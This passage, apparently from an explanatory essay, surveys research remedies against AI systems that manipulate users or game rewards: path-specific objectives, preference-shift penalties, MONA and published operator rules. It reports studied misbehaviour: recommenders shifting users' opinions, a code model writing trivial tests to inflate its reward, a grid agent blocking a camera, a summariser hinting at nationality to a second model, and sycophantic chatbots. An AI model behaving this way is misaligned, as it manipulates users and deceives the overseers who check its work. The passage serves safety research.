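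### Leaving selected effects out of the score

A developer can instead train a system so that it gains nothing from changing people in certain ways. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a situation "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be and deliberate action could easily harm it. Political opinions are an example. Their method scores an action $a$ by

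$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a},$$

the total score the action would bring if the delicate part $\mathbf{Z}$ developed as it would have under some default action $\bar a$. The policy $\pi$ fixes what the system does later.

In the example of political posts, ordinary training favours them because they shift users' opinions and so get more clicks. A path-specific objective with apolitical posts as the default uses the click rate political posts would get if opinions stayed as they were, which is 30%. It therefore favours apolitical posts, which get 35%.

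The system doesn't try to keep the delicate part constant. In another example, a person blocks an agent's short route to an ice-cream cone. Under ordinary training, the agent learns to push the person into a river. The path-specific agent has no reason to do this, so it takes the long way round, but it uses the short route if the person has already fallen in for some other reason.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news feed that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the system gain from users' loyalty. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, accuracy barely fell, and the calculation added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, by contrast, slowed the drift at first but increased it later.

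Interests still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations had some effect. The method removes only the incentive to change people, so it protects them only if a system's unintended effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it is hard to prove. A recommender that accurately picks the articles a user finds most interesting can still do harm if those articles happen to radicalise him.

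The method also requires a correct causal model and a way to observe things like beliefs. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure the quantity it needs, because nobody can observe a user who has seen the posts but whose opinions developed as if he hadn't. Developers therefore have to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

Removing an effect from the score can bring back neglect. If developers of the helping planner treated people's preparation as delicate, training would assume that everyone prepares regardless of what the planner does, and guaranteed help would look best again. Path-specific objectives at least let developers treat preferences as delicate while still counting effects on preparation, whereas context swapping blocks both.

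### Penalising changes in preferences

Training can also penalise a system for changing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on what simulated users saw and chose, then used it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. The training objective for the recommender scores each chosen item against three sets of preferences: those users have at that point, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. An item that appeals only to preferences the recommender has created scores badly on the last two.

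The researchers gave the three scores equal weight. The table shows results when training and testing used the true simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

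Without a penalty, the recommender with a long horizon pushed users strongly towards one set of preferences, and the myopic one pushed them the same way, but less. The penalty kept users much closer to their starting preferences and to those they would have developed with random recommendations, but it reduced engagement by almost 30%.

The sum rose partly because the penalised recommender was trained to raise it. The researchers also chose a simulation in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change people. When they trained and judged recommenders with the learned user model instead, it ranked them correctly but put the unpenalised one's sum at 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4, so a developer who relied on the model would have underestimated the damage.

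The penalty applies to welcome changes as well as harmful ones. A recommender that leads someone from pop songs to a lasting love of opera would lose points. Carroll and colleagues accept this caution so that they don't have to define a good change. They also call starting preferences a crude standard, and random recommendations only roughly approximate life without a recommender. The penalty may be acceptable for a music service, but it would count against much of what a tutor is meant to do.

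### Asking an overseer to look ahead

A system can learn far-sighted behaviour without a long training horizon if someone else does the looking ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a system to choose, in each situation $s$, the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. MONA leaves out the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would add, so an action gets no reward for setting up a later trick unless the overseer already thinks the action is a good idea.

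In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a piece of software and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended only on whether the tests were correct, and the second on how many of them the code passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, so it earned a high reward for code that failed better tests. Training with MONA on the same rewards produced a lower measured score but better code.

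In another test, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score with both. Agents with longer planning horizons were more likely to do this. When the overseer's judgments were less accurate, though, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. An overseer with good foresight can therefore replace some of the system's own planning, but if its foresight is poor, the longer horizon needed for good performance also makes cheating more likely.

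These experiments involved code, loan applications and boxes rather than people whose behaviour changes. Used on Alice's assistant, the method would remove its reason to make her easier to please next month, provided the overseer valued her original request. The method could also reduce neglect if applied to the helping planner. An overseer who understood how people respond could penalise each act of help outside the 70% rule by more than the 1 unit it gains. The planner would then follow the rule while considering only the present step, but the overseer would already have to know the right rule.

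MONA and hindsight simulation conflict on whether feedback should depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues found that tricks returned when approval depended on what happened next. In their loan test, a model had to summarise each application without revealing the applicant's nationality. When approval depended on the decisions of a second, frozen model, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider approval based on foresight safer for very capable future systems.

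The disagreement depends on whether the prediction or the later judgment of the outcome is easier to corrupt. The shopper's prediction was poor because the chatbot could lie about a product, but the outcome was easy to check. In the loan test, the outcome score rewarded the wrong thing. Many well-being measures resemble the loan test, because a system can raise a later satisfaction score by changing the person or their answers. Hindsight works best when the outcome is a matter of fact, such as whether a booking went through.

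MONA can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as a flattering reply, or stop a system from trying to mislead the overseer. It also stops a system from learning good plans that the overseer wouldn't recognise, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts first took for a blunder. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring could still catch most tricks. Developers who use MONA can still bring back the incentive that it removed if they choose between finished models by users' later activity.

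### Binding the operator to a rule

All these remedies change what a system learns, but people respond to what they expect it to do later. In the helping example, a 0.7 probability of help works only if people trust the planner to keep to that probability. To earn that trust, an operator could publish the rule and decide who gets help by a public lottery. Anyone could then see if the planner helped someone who lost the lottery.

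The rule must also last long enough for people to plan around it. If an operator retrains the planner every month, a person who prepares this month can't know what help will be available when she needs it. The operator could reduce this problem by updating the planner only on fixed dates and announcing changes well in advance, much as Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic policy. The distilled rule from the pool game shows that a learned policy is sometimes simple enough to publish.

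Keeping a commitment can lower well-being when circumstances change. Suppose that in a bad year, a person who prepares has a 60% chance of ending in need instead of the usual 20%. At the published 70% chance of help, preparing is now worth 6.5 and not preparing 7.5, so people stop preparing. Turning away 30% of those in need no longer gives anyone a reason to prepare, and the average total would be higher if the planner helped everyone.

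| Rule | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | 5 | 5 |
| Help with probability 0.7 every year | 6.94 | 4.7 |
| Help with probability 0.7, but always in bad years | 6.94 | 5 |

With these figures, the rigid rule still does better than guaranteed help unless bad years outnumber ordinary ones by more than six to one. A rule with an exception for bad years does better still, but only if the operator can't decide what counts as one. The exception could depend on a published figure compiled by an independent body, such as the unemployment rate, though that would give governments another reason to interfere with it.

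Publishing a rule also shows people how to exploit it. This matters little in the pool game, where the planner can see what each player returns. But if a rule gives more help to people who report low well-being, everyone knows they can get more help by reporting low well-being. Published rules therefore work better when they depend on things the operator can check.

Binding an operator does little against exploitation that a system has already learned. If a chatbot manipulates vulnerable users, freezing it preserves the manipulation. Publishing the rule a system follows can help, because outsiders can check a short rule for bad incentives, but nobody can yet describe a chatbot's whole behaviour in a short rule. Anderson and colleagues make the more modest request that companies state what each mode is trained to achieve, repeat the same well-being tests after major updates, and report whether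 a new version agrees with users more often. This would warn people of changes without committing companies to avoid them.

Limiting updates to assistants too strictly is also dangerous. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, which it could not have done under a two-year freeze. An operator could avoid this problem by promising notice before it introduces new behaviour, while keeping the right to return to an earlier version at once.
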